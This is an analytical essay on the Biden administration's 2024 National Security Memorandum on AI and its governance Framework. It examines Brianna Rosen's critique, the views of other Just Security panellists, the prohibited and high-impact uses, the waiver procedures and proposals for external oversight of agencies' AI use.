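# Brianna Rosen on the Biden administration's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

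## The memorandum, the Framework and the Just Security panel

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, a directive on how US military, intelligence and other security agencies should adopt AI and govern their use of it. The next day Brianna Rosen, a former official of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, assessed the memorandum in an expert panel at Just Security, a law and policy forum at New York University School of Law. Rosen called its release a watershed in US policy, but doubted whether its safeguards were strong enough, because agencies could waive them and no outside body had to check what the agencies did. President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential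 Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

### Why there was a memorandum

The memorandum grew out of Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023. According to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), section 4.8 of the order required national security officials in the White House to prepare a memorandum that would guide the adoption of AI for national security and address how adversaries might use it. By Rosen's account, a year of intensive interagency work followed.

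On 28 March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued its own rules for agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-24-10. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, another member of the Just Security panel, pointed out that the memorandum excluded national security systems, meaning the information systems that the government uses for intelligence, military or related classified work. Biden's executive order had called for NSM-25 five months before the OMB guidance, so this exclusion could not have prompted the order. It does explain the form of the new national security rules, which Biden directed to serve as a "national security-focused counterpart" to M-24-10 and to stay as consistent with it as was feasible.

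Security agencies had escaped general rules on AI before. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights contained an exception for national security. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist on the panel who had worked on science policy in the White House, had co-written it. Patel noted that the European Union's AI Act, passed earlier in 2024, had not dealt with the problem either. This history makes Rosen's word "watershed" easier to understand. Even the panellists who thought the new rules much too weak gave the administration some credit for writing them.

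### Three lines of effort

Rosen summarizes the memorandum in three parts. The first is about securing American leadership in AI "through people, hardware, and power". Biden told the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use their legal powers to bring foreign AI specialists into the country. He told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for AI infrastructure and for the power plants and transmission lines that supply it. Intelligence officials had to look for points in the AI supply chain that a foreign government could disrupt.

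The same part of the memorandum contained a programme of safety testing, which Rosen's summary leaves out. The AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Commerce, was to seek to test at least two frontier models (general-purpose systems near the limit of current performance) before their public release, checking in particular whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy were to build up classified testing for cyber and nuclear dangers. The institute could test models only with the companies' consent. Although it was the civilian body with the clearest technical mandate, it had no say over the AI that security agencies wanted for their own work, where Rosen found too little checking. Biden left the evaluation of those systems to the agencies considering their use.

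The second line of effort Rosen describes is to harness AI to transform "the full spectrum of military and intelligence operations". Biden's wording of this objective called for harnessing powerful AI "with appropriate safeguards". Rosen leaves those words out of her paraphrase and discusses the safeguards separately. Much of this part of the memorandum was administrative. Within 30 days the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to set up a working group on buying AI, and within 150 days the Pentagon had to study which AI systems it could develop or share with allies. This part also included section 4.2, on governance and risk management, which is the subject of almost all of Rosen's criticisms.

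The third line is to strengthen partnerships and international norms. The State Department had 120 days to produce a strategy for promoting American norms on AI abroad, including guidance on engaging with competitors. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, said more about this part than any other panellist. He thought it fell short because it relied on non-binding declarations when binding treaties were needed.

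### The directive and the rulebook

Section 4.2(e) of the memorandum called for guidance on AI activities so risky that agencies must not undertake them, but did not name any. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), lists nine prohibited uses and covers "high-impact" uses at greater length. A use is high-impact when AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen serious risks. The entry *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, dates the Framework to 24 October, the same day as the memorandum.

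Biden's memorandum set the Framework's minimum contents. Every covered agency had to have a Chief AI Officer and an AI Governance Board of senior officials. The Framework also had to include guidance on prohibited and high-impact uses, minimum practices for high-impact uses, a yearly inventory of those uses, training, whistleblower protections, and a waiver process. The White House organized the Framework into four pillars: restrictions on use, minimum risk management practices, cataloguing and monitoring, and training and accountability. Department heads had to issue or update guidance for their own components within 180 days and review it every year.

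The documents also differed in who could change them. Changing the memorandum required a decision by the president, but changes to the Framework needed only the approval of the Deputies Committee, a National Security Council committee of the departments' second-ranking officials. Venkatasubramanian thought this was good policy design because the rules could keep up with the technology and its uses without a new presidential directive. Rosen also wanted the Framework to be flexible and regularly updated.

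One drawback is that a committee able to add prohibited uses can also remove them. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute also observed that the separation made changes easier, and he wanted officials to keep reassessing the categories so that they did not unduly limit uses of AI for national security. Venkatasubramanian and Pugh were both content with the mechanism but hoped for different results from it. The memorandum's list of minimum contents applied to any successor to the Framework as well, so the deputies could rewrite the list of prohibited uses but not eliminate it.

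In discussing waivers, Rosen wrongly describes "covered agencies" as the intelligence community. Biden defined the term to also include any other federal agency, except the Executive Office of the President, when it uses AI as a component of a national security system. The definition could therefore cover the Pentagon's combat forces and the immigration authorities. Elsewhere in her comment, Rosen describes the Framework as the first government-wide one on AI risk management, which is closer to Biden's definition, although the Framework governed only national security systems.

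The OMB guidance applied to everything else. The White House specified that all federal use of AI would fall under either that guidance, M-24-10 and its successors, or the Framework. It also applied the rules to the particular function that relied on AI, not to the whole information system around it. Patel saw a practical difficulty, because the public had no way of knowing which set of rules the government had applied to which programmes. To judge the safeguards on a border screening tool, for example, an outsider would first have to find out which set the agency was following.

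Both documents were internal executive branch instructions. Each included a disclaimer that it created no right a person could enforce against the government in court.

### Rosen and the other panellists

Rosen previously spent a decade as a US civil servant working on national security, including at the National Security Council and in the Office of the Vice President, according to Just Security's biography, *Brianna Rosen*. At the time of the panel she was a senior fellow at Just Security and a strategy and policy fellow at the University of Oxford. She is now an executive editor at Just Security and executive director of the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, also lists her as its research director for frontier security in its profile, *Brianna Rosen*. She has continued to write about military AI.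 The publications listed in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Brianna Rosen* include an April 2026 paper on AI systems that support military decisions, which she considers a neglected source of risk.

The nine contributors to the Just Security panel wanted quite different things from the policy, and they differed in which of the two documents they discussed.

| Panellist | Post in October 2024 | Standpoint | Text discussed |
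|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Professor of computer science, Brown University; former White House science policy official | Sceptical of security agencies' promises, encouraged that the rules went as far as they did | Both |
| Ashley Deeks | Law professor, University of Virginia; former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council | Wants agencies that work in secret to justify their use of AI to outsiders, Congress included | Memorandum; Framework as still to come |
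| Brianna Rosen | Just Security and University of Oxford | A watershed, with too little accountability | Memorandum; Framework as still to come |
| Thompson Chengeta | Professor of international law, Liverpool John Moores University | Wants binding treaties on military AI | Memorandum, chiefly its international section |
| Faiza Patel | Brennan Center, Liberty and National Security Program | Welcomes the rules, objects to secrecy and reliance on internal oversight | Both |
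| Justin Hendrix | Editor, Tech Policy Press | Sees a plan to expand surveillance and military power beneath the language of rights | Memorandum |
| Patrick Toomey | American Civil Liberties Union, National Security Project | Finds the protection of individuals far too weak | Both |
| Brandon Pugh | R Street Institute | Fears that restrictions could hold the United States back against China | Memorandum; Framework as still to come |
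| Bill Drexel | Center for a New American Security | Backs the push for computing power, wants more AI development in poorer countries | Memorandum |

Three of the nine panellists had worked in the White House, and two represented organisations that campaign for civil liberties. None was a serving official or worked for an AI company. Several made the same complaint about oversight, and their agreement is some evidence for it because they drew on different professional experience. But nobody on the panel had the job of explaining why an intelligence agency might resist an outside reviewer.

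The last column of the table matters for describing what Rosen thought. She writes that the memorandum "envisions" a Framework and that the Framework "will outline" minimum practices. Her definition of high-impact AI follows the memorandum word for word, while the Framework lists the same items in a different order. Deeks goes further and offers advice to "those developing the AI Framework", when the finished text was already public. Pugh also describes the Framework in the future tense. None of them explains why. The simplest guess is that they worked quickly from the memorandum, the longer and more prominent of the two documents released the day before.

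This may have led Rosen to misread the memorandum. She praises it for calling for additional safeguards "to be applied by members of the military and intelligence communities", and connects them with the use of AI in military targeting. The closest passage in the memorandum asks for additional safeguards *for* service members, federal civilian employees and people with a job offer from a covered agency. The Framework sets out these safeguards, which require agencies to consult their workers about AI that affects them, notify people when AI has informed an employment decision against them, and offer a way to dispute the decision where practicable. If Rosen meant this passage, she mistook employment protections for limits on operations.

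Unlike Rosen, Venkatasubramanian, Patel and Toomey comment on the Framework's wording. Venkatasubramanian welcomed the entry on detecting emotions, while Patel and Toomey thought that most of the prohibitions were too narrow to restrain much. Rosen gives no opinion on any individual prohibited use. Her objection to waivers rests on the single sentence in which Biden told agencies to create a waiver process, and she does not mention the conditions that the Framework attached.

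## Prohibited uses and high-impact uses

The Framework separated risky uses of AI into two main groups, prohibited and high-impact. Covered agencies could not pursue a prohibited use, and the White House gave no official the power to waive a prohibition. Agencies could pursue a high-impact use if they first carried out the minimum practices, which were checks on the system and the people who ran it. Their Chief AI Officers could waive some of those checks. An agency with a doubtful programme therefore had good reason to want it classed as high-impact rather than prohibited.

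### The nine prohibitions

The White House listed nine prohibited uses and attached words to each that determine how far it reaches.

| An agency must not use AI to | Words that set the limit |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights, such as free speech, association and assembly | "based solely on" that exercise |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | "unlawfully" |
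| Disadvantage someone for their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | "unlawfully" |
| Detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state from data about them | "except for a lawful and justified reason", such as the health of government staff who consent |
| Infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data, such as images of the face | "relying solely on" such data |
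| Estimate collateral damage and casualties before an attack, including whether noncombatants are present | Allowed with rigorous testing throughout the system's life and careful oversight by the trained staff responsible for the estimates |
| Decide a person's immigration status, asylum claim or admission to the United States | "final determination" |
| Produce and circulate intelligence reports | Applies to reports "based solely on AI outputs" that do not sufficiently warn readers of this |
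| Remove the human "in the loop" from a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | Applies to actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision |

The list prohibited agencies from using AI only "with the intent or purpose" of doing the things on it, so it did not cover unintended results. For example, it would not forbid a visitor-screening tool that accidentally treated members of one religion worse than others, although the White House separately told agencies not to use AI in any way that violated US or international law. The two entries with the word "unlawfully" add little to that instruction, because they cover only conduct that was already illegal without AI.

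The entry on nuclear weapons is among the firmest. It requires a human to remain involved, without exception, both in actions that inform the president's decision, such as assessing a warning of an attack, and in carrying out the order. AI could still help, for example by searching satellite data for missile launches. The weakness is that the White House did not say what the human had to do, so an officer with ten seconds to confirm a computer's warning would arguably still be "in the loop".

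The ban on detecting emotions is much looser. It allows exceptions for any "lawful and justified reason", and gives the health of consenting staff only as an example. An interrogator could argue that preventing an attack justified using software to judge whether a detainee was frightened. Even so, the rule was stricter than the one for civilian agencies. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB presumed that detecting emotions affected people's rights, and it required safeguards but did not prohibit the practice. Covington pointed out that OMB's memoranda contained no categorical prohibitions.

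On protected speech, the ban applies only when an agency profiles, targets or tracks someone solely for exercising their rights. Covington's summary omits "solely" and so describes a far wider ban than the one the White House issued.

### What makes a use high-impact

A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, and that decision or action "could exacerbate or create significant risks" to safety, privacy, civil liberties, civil rights, human rights, democratic values, international norms or national security. Agencies had to review every existing or planned use of AI against this definition.

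"A principal basis" is a weaker requirement than "the principal basis", because a decision can have several main grounds and the AI's output only has to be one of them. If an analyst decides based on other evidence and then glances at the AI's score, the score is probably not a principal basis. The White House did not define the phrase, which OMB had already used in its own guidance.

The second half of the definition is easy to meet, because "could" requires only a possibility of harm and "exacerbate" covers decisions that worsen an existing danger. The agency has to judge for itself which risks are "significant". The risk also has to come from the decision, not from a fault in the software, so a perfectly accurate tool can be high-impact. OMB's test for AI that affects rights was narrower on this point, because the decision had to have a legal or similarly significant effect on a specific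 person or organisation.

The White House then listed activities for which it presumed that the use was high-impact:

- identifying or tracking people in real time, from biometric data alone, for military or law enforcement action;
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another threat to national security, to inform decisions that could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry to the country or constitutional rights;
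- determining someone's immigration status, asylum claim or admission;
- any activity on OMB's list of sensitive uses, if it takes place in the United States, affects US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) or bears on immigration;
- work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials and devices that might unintentionally prove usable as weapons;
- running malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, where it might misbehave, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure;
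- using AI as the only means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis.

The test for these activities is easier to meet. They qualify if the AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome, even if the agency denies that the output was a principal basis for any decision or action. The word "presumed" implies that an agency could rebut the presumption. OMB let a Chief AI Officer do so with a documented risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days. The White House described no such procedure in the Framework, so it is unclear how an agency would do this or who would find out.

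The list has no entry for choosing military targets, which is surprising because Rosen named targeting as something the government was already using AI for. The White House left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. OMB's list includes applying "kinetic force", but the conditions on that entry would normally exclude a strike on foreigners abroad. Software that helps people choose targets might still come under the rules. If it labels someone a suspected terrorist and the label could affect their safety, the entry on classifying threats covers it. A tool that picks out buildings or vehicles would have to meet the general definition. It probably would if commanders relied on it, since a mistaken strike kills people, but the agency would have to reach that conclusion itself.

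Decisions about federal personnel form a separate category. It covers AI whose output is "a significant basis" for a decision with serious consequences for service members, civilian staff or people with a job offer. "Significant" is a lower threshold than "principal". The White House presumed that AI belonged in this category if it significantly influenced hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, performance ratings or medical diagnoses. For these uses, agencies had to follow all the minimum practices and the extra employment protections.

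### The minimum practices

Agencies had until 22 April 2025, 180 days after the White House issued the Framework, to begin following twelve practices before using new or existing high-impact AI.

For high-impact uses, agencies had to begin with a risk and impact assessment. The agency had to set out what the AI was for, what benefit it expected, why AI suited the task better than the alternatives, what the risks were and how the system could fail. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the AI. The assessment also covered where the data came from, whether the source was reliable, whether the data reflected the range of cases the system would handle, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. An agency that could not see a supplier's data had to obtain a description of it.

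Next, the agency tests the system in realistic conditions. It should not use the AI if the tests do not confirm that it works and that the risks are under control. A reviewer who was not directly involved in developing the system then evaluates it for its planned use and makes the evaluation available to the agency's AI Governance Board. This reviewer can be the agency's own Chief AI Officer, and the White House required this evaluation only "to the extent practicable". The agency also has to look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, for example by checking whether the system is less accurate for some demographic groups.

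The agency must train operators in the AI system's limits and likely failures, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. It must make clear which humans are accountable for decisions and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. It also needs a process for getting senior leaders' approval for uses that are especially risky or could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy.

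Once the AI is in use, the agency keeps monitoring and testing it, has people review it "at appropriate intervals" and mitigates new risks "as appropriate". OMB was firmer with civilian agencies. It required a human review at least once a year and told agencies to stop using any AI system whose risks they could not reduce to an acceptable level. The Framework does not order agencies to stop using a system over risks that emerge after it is in use.

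On the Just Security panel, Rosen said the practices cover data quality, testing, bias, monitoring, training and oversight. Her list follows Biden's memorandum but omits its first item, the assessment of expected benefits and potential risks. That is arguably the practice most likely to stop a programme, because a tool can pass its tests and still not be worth the harm. Patel, who said she had not studied the safeguards in detail, welcomed the check on data quality as an addition to the OMB rules. OMB already required that check, without the words "to the extent practicable" that the White House added in its version.

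Rosen called the additional safeguards for the military and intelligence services "a key provision". She seems to have misread employment protections, but other parts of the Framework come closer to what she described. Agencies had to identify and address risks particular to their own work, adding further practices if appropriate. Department heads had to add prohibited or high-impact categories "as needed" and publish them, apart from any classified details. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) then wrote the Framework's restrictions and practices into the intelligence agencies' own rules. ODNI's directive *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 17 January, also let the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer add more. But these measures are a weak basis for calling the provision "key", because they left the extra safeguards to the discretion of the organisations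 that would have to follow them.

### An invented watchlist tool

Suppose an agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) builds an AI tool, as part of a national security system, to find candidates for a terrorist watchlist. The tool reads the political posts and travel records of 50,000 people and ranks them by estimated danger. Analysts spend a few minutes on each of the top 200 and nominate most of them. The 50,000 include a brother and sister who took all the same trips. The sister, who also posted angry criticism of US foreign policy, ranks 150th, while her brother ranks 20,000th.

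The posts are the only reason the sister is near the top and her brother is not. But the agency could say that it did not target her "solely" for her speech, because her travel also contributed to her score. Her lawyer might reply that US law protects travel too, and the agency would then need another factor, such as how she paid for her ticket. The ban on burdening free speech does not contain the word "solely", but anyone relying on it would have to show that the burden was unlawful and that the agency intended it.

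The high-impact rules probably apply. The tool helps classify people as suspected terrorists, and being on the list could affect their ability to enter the country. The analysts never look at the other 49,800 people, so the ranking significantly influences who ends up on the list. That is enough for the presumption, even if the agency argues that the analysts' judgement, not the ranking, was the principal basis for each nomination.

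The agency would then have to show that the tool finds dangerous people better than its existing methods. This would be hard, because very few travellers are terrorists and there would be little evidence to test the ranking against. The agency would have to check whether the tool attributes posts to the right person, whether it misreads sarcasm or foreign languages, and whether it wrongly flags people of some religions or ethnic groups more often than others. Someone outside the development team would normally evaluate it. The analysts would need training in how the tool fails, and spending only a few minutes on each person would be hard to defend as appropriate oversight. The agency would also have to list the tool in its yearly inventory for the president's national security adviser. It could meet all these requirements and still keep using the political posts.

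The agency would not have to tell the sister anything. OMB required civilian agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, where the law allowed, and to give them a way to contest it where practicable. The White House gave similar protections to federal personnel but left them out of the practices for other high-impact uses. If the agency used AI in denying a customs officer a promotion, the officer would therefore have a better claim to an explanation than a traveller on the watchlist. Toomey called the lack of notice and redress "a huge hole". Agencies have an obvious reason not to alert a real suspect, and he accepted that the timing and content of any notice would depend on the context.

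### Whether the lists were too narrow or too restrictive

Patel and Toomey both object to the word "solely". On the Just Security panel, Patel argued that agencies can typically point to some factor besides speech. Toomey added that intelligence work at DHS and the FBI had long shown how easily officials get round such rules by citing another reason, however vague. Watchlisting guidance leaked in 2014 used similar wording, ruling out nominating someone for First Amendment-protected activity "alone" (The Blaze, 2014). ACLU's *Watchlisting Guidance Takeaways* concluded that the government's standards were so loose that people would probably end up on the list for innocent or protected conduct anyway. The ACLU, which is Toomey's organisation, based this prediction on the text of the rules rather than a count of cases.

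*National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, an earlier Just Security article by Patel and Toomey, describes how DHS used social media monitoring tools during the 2020 racial justice protests to compile dossiers on protesters and journalists. DHS also relied on secret algorithms to pick out travellers for closer scrutiny. These examples do not prove that officials invented a second reason each time, but they show that DHS had used such tools on people engaged in political activity, so the hypothetical watchlist is not far-fetched.

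The White House could have used a stricter word than "solely", such as "substantially". ODNI used similar wording in its directive, which told intelligence agencies to inform recipients when AI had produced or "substantially influenced" the data they received, unless security prevented it. A ban on targeting people substantially because of protected speech would have covered the hypothetical tool. Security agencies would have had a serious objection, since US law often protects even open praise for a terrorist group, and analysts would want to take such praise into account. The disagreement is about how far protected speech may count against someone, and the White House's choice of "solely" allowed it to count heavily.

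Patel's broader complaint is that most of the prohibitions are very narrow, and the text supports this. The narrowness matters less than it might because many uses the prohibitions do not cover still count as high-impact. For example, an AI system that recommends refusing asylum is not prohibited if an official signs the decision, because the system does not make the final determination, but the minimum practices apply to it. A Chief AI Officer could waive those practices, though.

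Venkatasubramanian was encouraged to see "even the idea" of prohibited uses, though he also noticed the caveats. His optimism is reasonable if the list is compared with earlier policy. The civilian rules had no such list, and the entries on casualty estimates and nuclear weapons set limits that do not depend on other laws. Patel and Toomey asked whether the list would protect a particular person from a particular agency, which is a harder test, so their views are compatible with his.

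Pugh worried that the lists could rule out too much. He argued that the United States should be careful not to restrict itself too much, because China and other competitors would not respect American limits. He gave no example of a useful project that the rules would block, and the prohibitions are unlikely to block one. They allow an agency to use AI to estimate casualties if it has tested the system and has trained people overseeing it. An untested estimate of how many civilians are in a building would be of doubtful military value.

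His worry has more force against the high-impact rules. Words such as "could" and "significant" might cover a large share of security work, and all twelve practices had to be in place before each use began. Department heads could add categories to the lists but could not remove the original ones. President Trump later made a similar complaint in NSPM-11, blaming "undue bureaucracy" for slowing the adoption of AI, but he also named no project that the rules had delayed. Pugh's case would be strongest for a unit that needed a new tool within days and had no time to test it properly, though the waiver process gave such a unit a way to go ahead.

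## Waivers and the missing outside check

Rosen does not object to waivers as such. She finds it unsurprising that the executive branch left its hands free. What troubles her is who decides and who finds out. Her objection takes up one dense paragraph of her contribution to the Just Security panel, and its steps are easier to test when laid out separately:

1. Agencies may set aside the safeguards on high-impact AI when the safeguards get in the way of critical missions.
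2. The agency that wants a waiver also runs the waiver process.
3. No external oversight board has to review the result.
4. Protection for whistleblowers, though welcome, is no substitute for such a board.
5. So the agencies end up "grading" their own homework.

Biden told agencies to create processes for waiving the safeguards, which had to balance them against the need "to preserve and advance critical agency missions and operations". Rosen relied on this instruction, which on its own would allow almost any waiver, since most agencies regard most of their work as critical. But the Framework set out a more demanding procedure.

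### How a waiver worked

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver, and the officer could not delegate that power. The officer first had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". Because of the "or", the officer could consult the lawyers and skip the privacy staff. Each waiver applied to a specific AI application or component, so an agency could not exempt all its surveillance software with one waiver. A waiver lasted up to a year. The officer had to review it annually and could renew it any number of times.

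The officer also had to give reasons in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context. One acceptable reason was that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, as it might if an agency could test a tool for religious bias only by collecting data on the religion of thousands of people. Another was "exceptionally grave damage to national security", a demanding standard that US officials also use to define top secret information. The third, "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", is much looser. The White House did not say how much delay or expense an agency had to accept, which left the officer granting the waiver to decide what counted as unacceptable.

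The White House specified who would learn of a waiver, and how much:

| Who | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agency leaders | Scope, justification and supporting evidence | Immediately |
| Department head and the president's national security adviser | The same | Within three days |
| Readers of the civil liberties and privacy officers' reports | The same, minus whatever would expose sources and methods | Annually |
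| The public | The total number of waivers and how many were active | Annually |

Patel described most of these duties on the panel, and she thought the one on civil liberties officers might prove important. A 2007 law already required those officers to report regularly to committees of Congress. As she and Toomey had explained in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, the reports also go to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent body that Congress set up after the 9/11 attacks to review counterterrorism programmes. Details of each waiver were therefore supposed to leave the agency, which is more disclosure than Rosen's account suggests. Deeks was right that Biden's memorandum required no reports to Congress, but the White House had added some through the 2007 law.

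The reports are still a modest answer to Rosen. Patel recalled that earlier ones had often been sanitized and thin, perhaps because agency leaders vetted them. She was waiting to see how much the new ones would reveal, and warned that too broad a reading of the exception for sources and methods might limit them further. The reports could also arrive after a waiver had been running for months, and none of the recipients had a vote on the waiver. The national security adviser could presumably press the officer to revoke it, but the White House did not require the adviser to do anything with the file.

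Suppose the agency wants to use its hypothetical watchlist tool before a summit, but checking it for bias would take four months. The Chief AI Officer waives the check, and the national security adviser receives the reasons three days later. A year later, a traveller might read that the department has granted six waivers, four of them still active, but would not know which tools they covered or which checks the agency had skipped. The department might not publish even that total, because the White House named only the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence as required to do so, adding other department heads "as appropriate".

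DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by ten experts for a research group at the Atlantic Council, praised the requirement for unclassified reports but judged the accountability mechanisms inadequate. This supports Rosen less than it seems to, because the summary faults poor training and guidance for staff, and two of the ten experts were Patel and Toomey.

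### The official with two jobs

Rosen is right that agencies ran their own waiver process, and the Chief AI Officer's role strengthens her point. Biden made this officer responsible for both promoting AI within the agency and managing its risks. The White House told the officer to remove barriers to AI, advocate for its benefits, oversee compliance, and chair the AI Governance Board or choose its chair. Since the officer could also serve as the independent evaluator of a system, one person could promote a tool, evaluate it and waive further tests.

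Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, suggested splitting the job in two, so that some officials would only do oversight. She cautioned that such officials can lose touch with operations, and that the rest of the agency can then ignore them. On the panel, she had said that neither the civil rights office nor the privacy office at the Department of Homeland Security stopped the department from profiling people by race and religion or compiling intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed the offices' weak legal powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders. The White House did tell department heads to give oversight officials enough information, training and money. Patel also wanted some of the agencies' new AI specialists to work only on oversight.

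Rosen's objection is too narrow because she mistakenly equates "covered agencies" with the intelligence community. The White House named the heads of the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, State, Treasury and Commerce alongside the Director of National Intelligence. So departments that police the border and investigate people inside the United States could also waive safeguards.

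Biden required seven organisations, including the Pentagon and the State Department, to report to him each year on how they had carried out the memorandum. He did not require this of DHS or the Justice Department, although their uses of AI are among the most likely to affect Americans directly.

### What a whistleblower could report

Biden told agencies to ensure that their whistleblower protections were "sufficient" for problems with AI. Rosen found this encouraging, and Deeks agreed that whistleblowers might help detect such problems. The White House added that all personnel who used AI in a national security system, or otherwise for military or intelligence purposes, had to be able to tell "relevant oversight officials" if they were concerned that it was improperly harming civil liberties, privacy or safety. It also asked agencies to consider accepting anonymous complaints.

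Rosen doesn't explain why this is a poor substitute for oversight, but one good reason is that people blow the whistle on misconduct, and a waiver makes it permissible to skip a test. An analyst who complained that nobody had checked the watchlist tool for bias would learn that the Chief AI Officer had approved skipping the check. The rule also covered people who "use" AI, which does not clearly include a contractor's engineer who built the system and knows where it fails.

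### The case for keeping control inside

None of the nine panellists argued that agencies should police themselves. Pugh came closest when he warned against restricting the United States while China ignored the same limits. The official texts and Deeks's account of how government works contain better arguments for internal control, though Deeks favours outside checks.

Secrecy is one obstacle to outside review. In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks told the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that governments rely on sensitive intelligence and technology that they have to hide from adversaries, and therefore from their own public. Even inside government, a lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets may know nothing of a counterterrorism operation. Each outside reviewer is another person who could leak. Deeks also said that internal checks, such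 as meetings of lawyers from different agencies, do important work that outsiders seldom notice.

Speed is another argument, because an agency may need a waiver most when it has no time to seek approval. The chain of command is a further argument. Biden wanted the armed forces to use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", and in a way that respected the president's authority over military operations. A board that could veto a tool would share in a military decision without having to answer for the result.

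These are good arguments against giving outsiders a veto, but much weaker ones against letting a cleared outsider read the file afterwards. PCLOB already had access to classified information, and Patel and Toomey pointed out that it had not complained in its reports of any trouble getting it. Rosen calls for a "mandatory external oversight board" but does not say what powers it should have, so it is unclear whether she wanted it to have a veto.

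### Deeks and the double black box

Deeks looks mainly to Congress. She describes AI in national security as a "double black box". The outer box is government secrecy, and the inner one is the AI, because even its designers often cannot tell why it reached a conclusion. Congress therefore struggles to find out what an agency is doing, and the agency cannot fully explain why its software recommended one target over another. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article previewing her book of the same name, Deeks worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which people with other aims and experience can help to correct. She does not accuse officials of bad faith.

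In the podcast she recounted an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues that illustrates the problem. They asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. On the same driving data, the groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. Some difference was to be expected because the instructions differed, but the programmers also had to settle questions that the speed limit left open, such as whether three seconds of speeding deserved a ticket. The law of war leaves far more questions open, so an overseer who knew only that a targeting tool "followed the law" would know little about the tool.

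On the panel, Deeks proposed that the National Security Council lead an interagency review of high-impact operations, with a high bar for any waiver from that review. She was thinking of the processes that earlier administrations used for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations. This would address the problem of agencies approving their own waivers, because officials from other departments could object. It would not satisfy Rosen's demand for external oversight, since all the reviewers would still work for the president.

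In her 2025 book from Oxford University Press, Deeks proposes a law modelled on the covert-action statute. The president would have to approve very high-risk uses of AI personally, with advice from several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. Deeks would also create a joint congressional committee on AI and perhaps an expert board like PCLOB. She was still recommending the covert-action model in a talk that Carnegie Mellon University reported in March 2026. By high-risk AI she chiefly means tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, a much smaller group than the Framework's high-impact uses. The president might therefore never have to approve a tool that only gets a traveller searched at every airport.

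Patel doubted that the covert-action model would fit. That model depends on separate operations that an official can describe to Congress, but an AI system supporting commanders in battle may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which of the system's outputs it wanted to hear about, and might lack the expertise to judge them.

Rozenshtein also objected that members of Congress could summon officials and still hear that nobody knew why the software had chosen a target. Deeks conceded that Congress probably could not examine the software's reasoning directly. But she replied that officials who expected such questions would have a reason to want systems whose choices they could explain, and that Congress could cut off funding until a tool became more accurate. She also accepted that Congress might choose not to act if China were pulling ahead. This is a serious weakness in her plan,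 which needs Congress to pass a law and then use the information it receives.

### A stronger board, and notice for individuals

Patel and Toomey took PCLOB as their starting point but did not think it could do the job as it stood. The chair was its only full-time member. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one identified as a technologist, and since its creation it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups. Its remit could also leave out AI that agencies used against racial justice protesters in the name of protecting federal monuments, or in counterintelligence programmes aimed at Chinese Americans.

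They wanted Congress either to expand PCLOB or to create a new authority to oversee all AI in national security systems. Its members would work full time and could examine training data, tests and models. They would also have access to any inventory of such AI that the White House set up. Under the Framework, agencies sent their inventories to the national security adviser and did not have to publish them. The proposed authority could recommend that an agency stop using a system but could not order it to, so the chain of command would stay intact and the authority's influence would depend on attention from Congress and the public.

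Patel and Toomey pointed out that PCLOB examines whole programmes, so it does little for one person whom an algorithm has wrongly flagged. On the panel, Toomey also asked for notice and redress for individuals, and said Biden's memorandum did not mention either.

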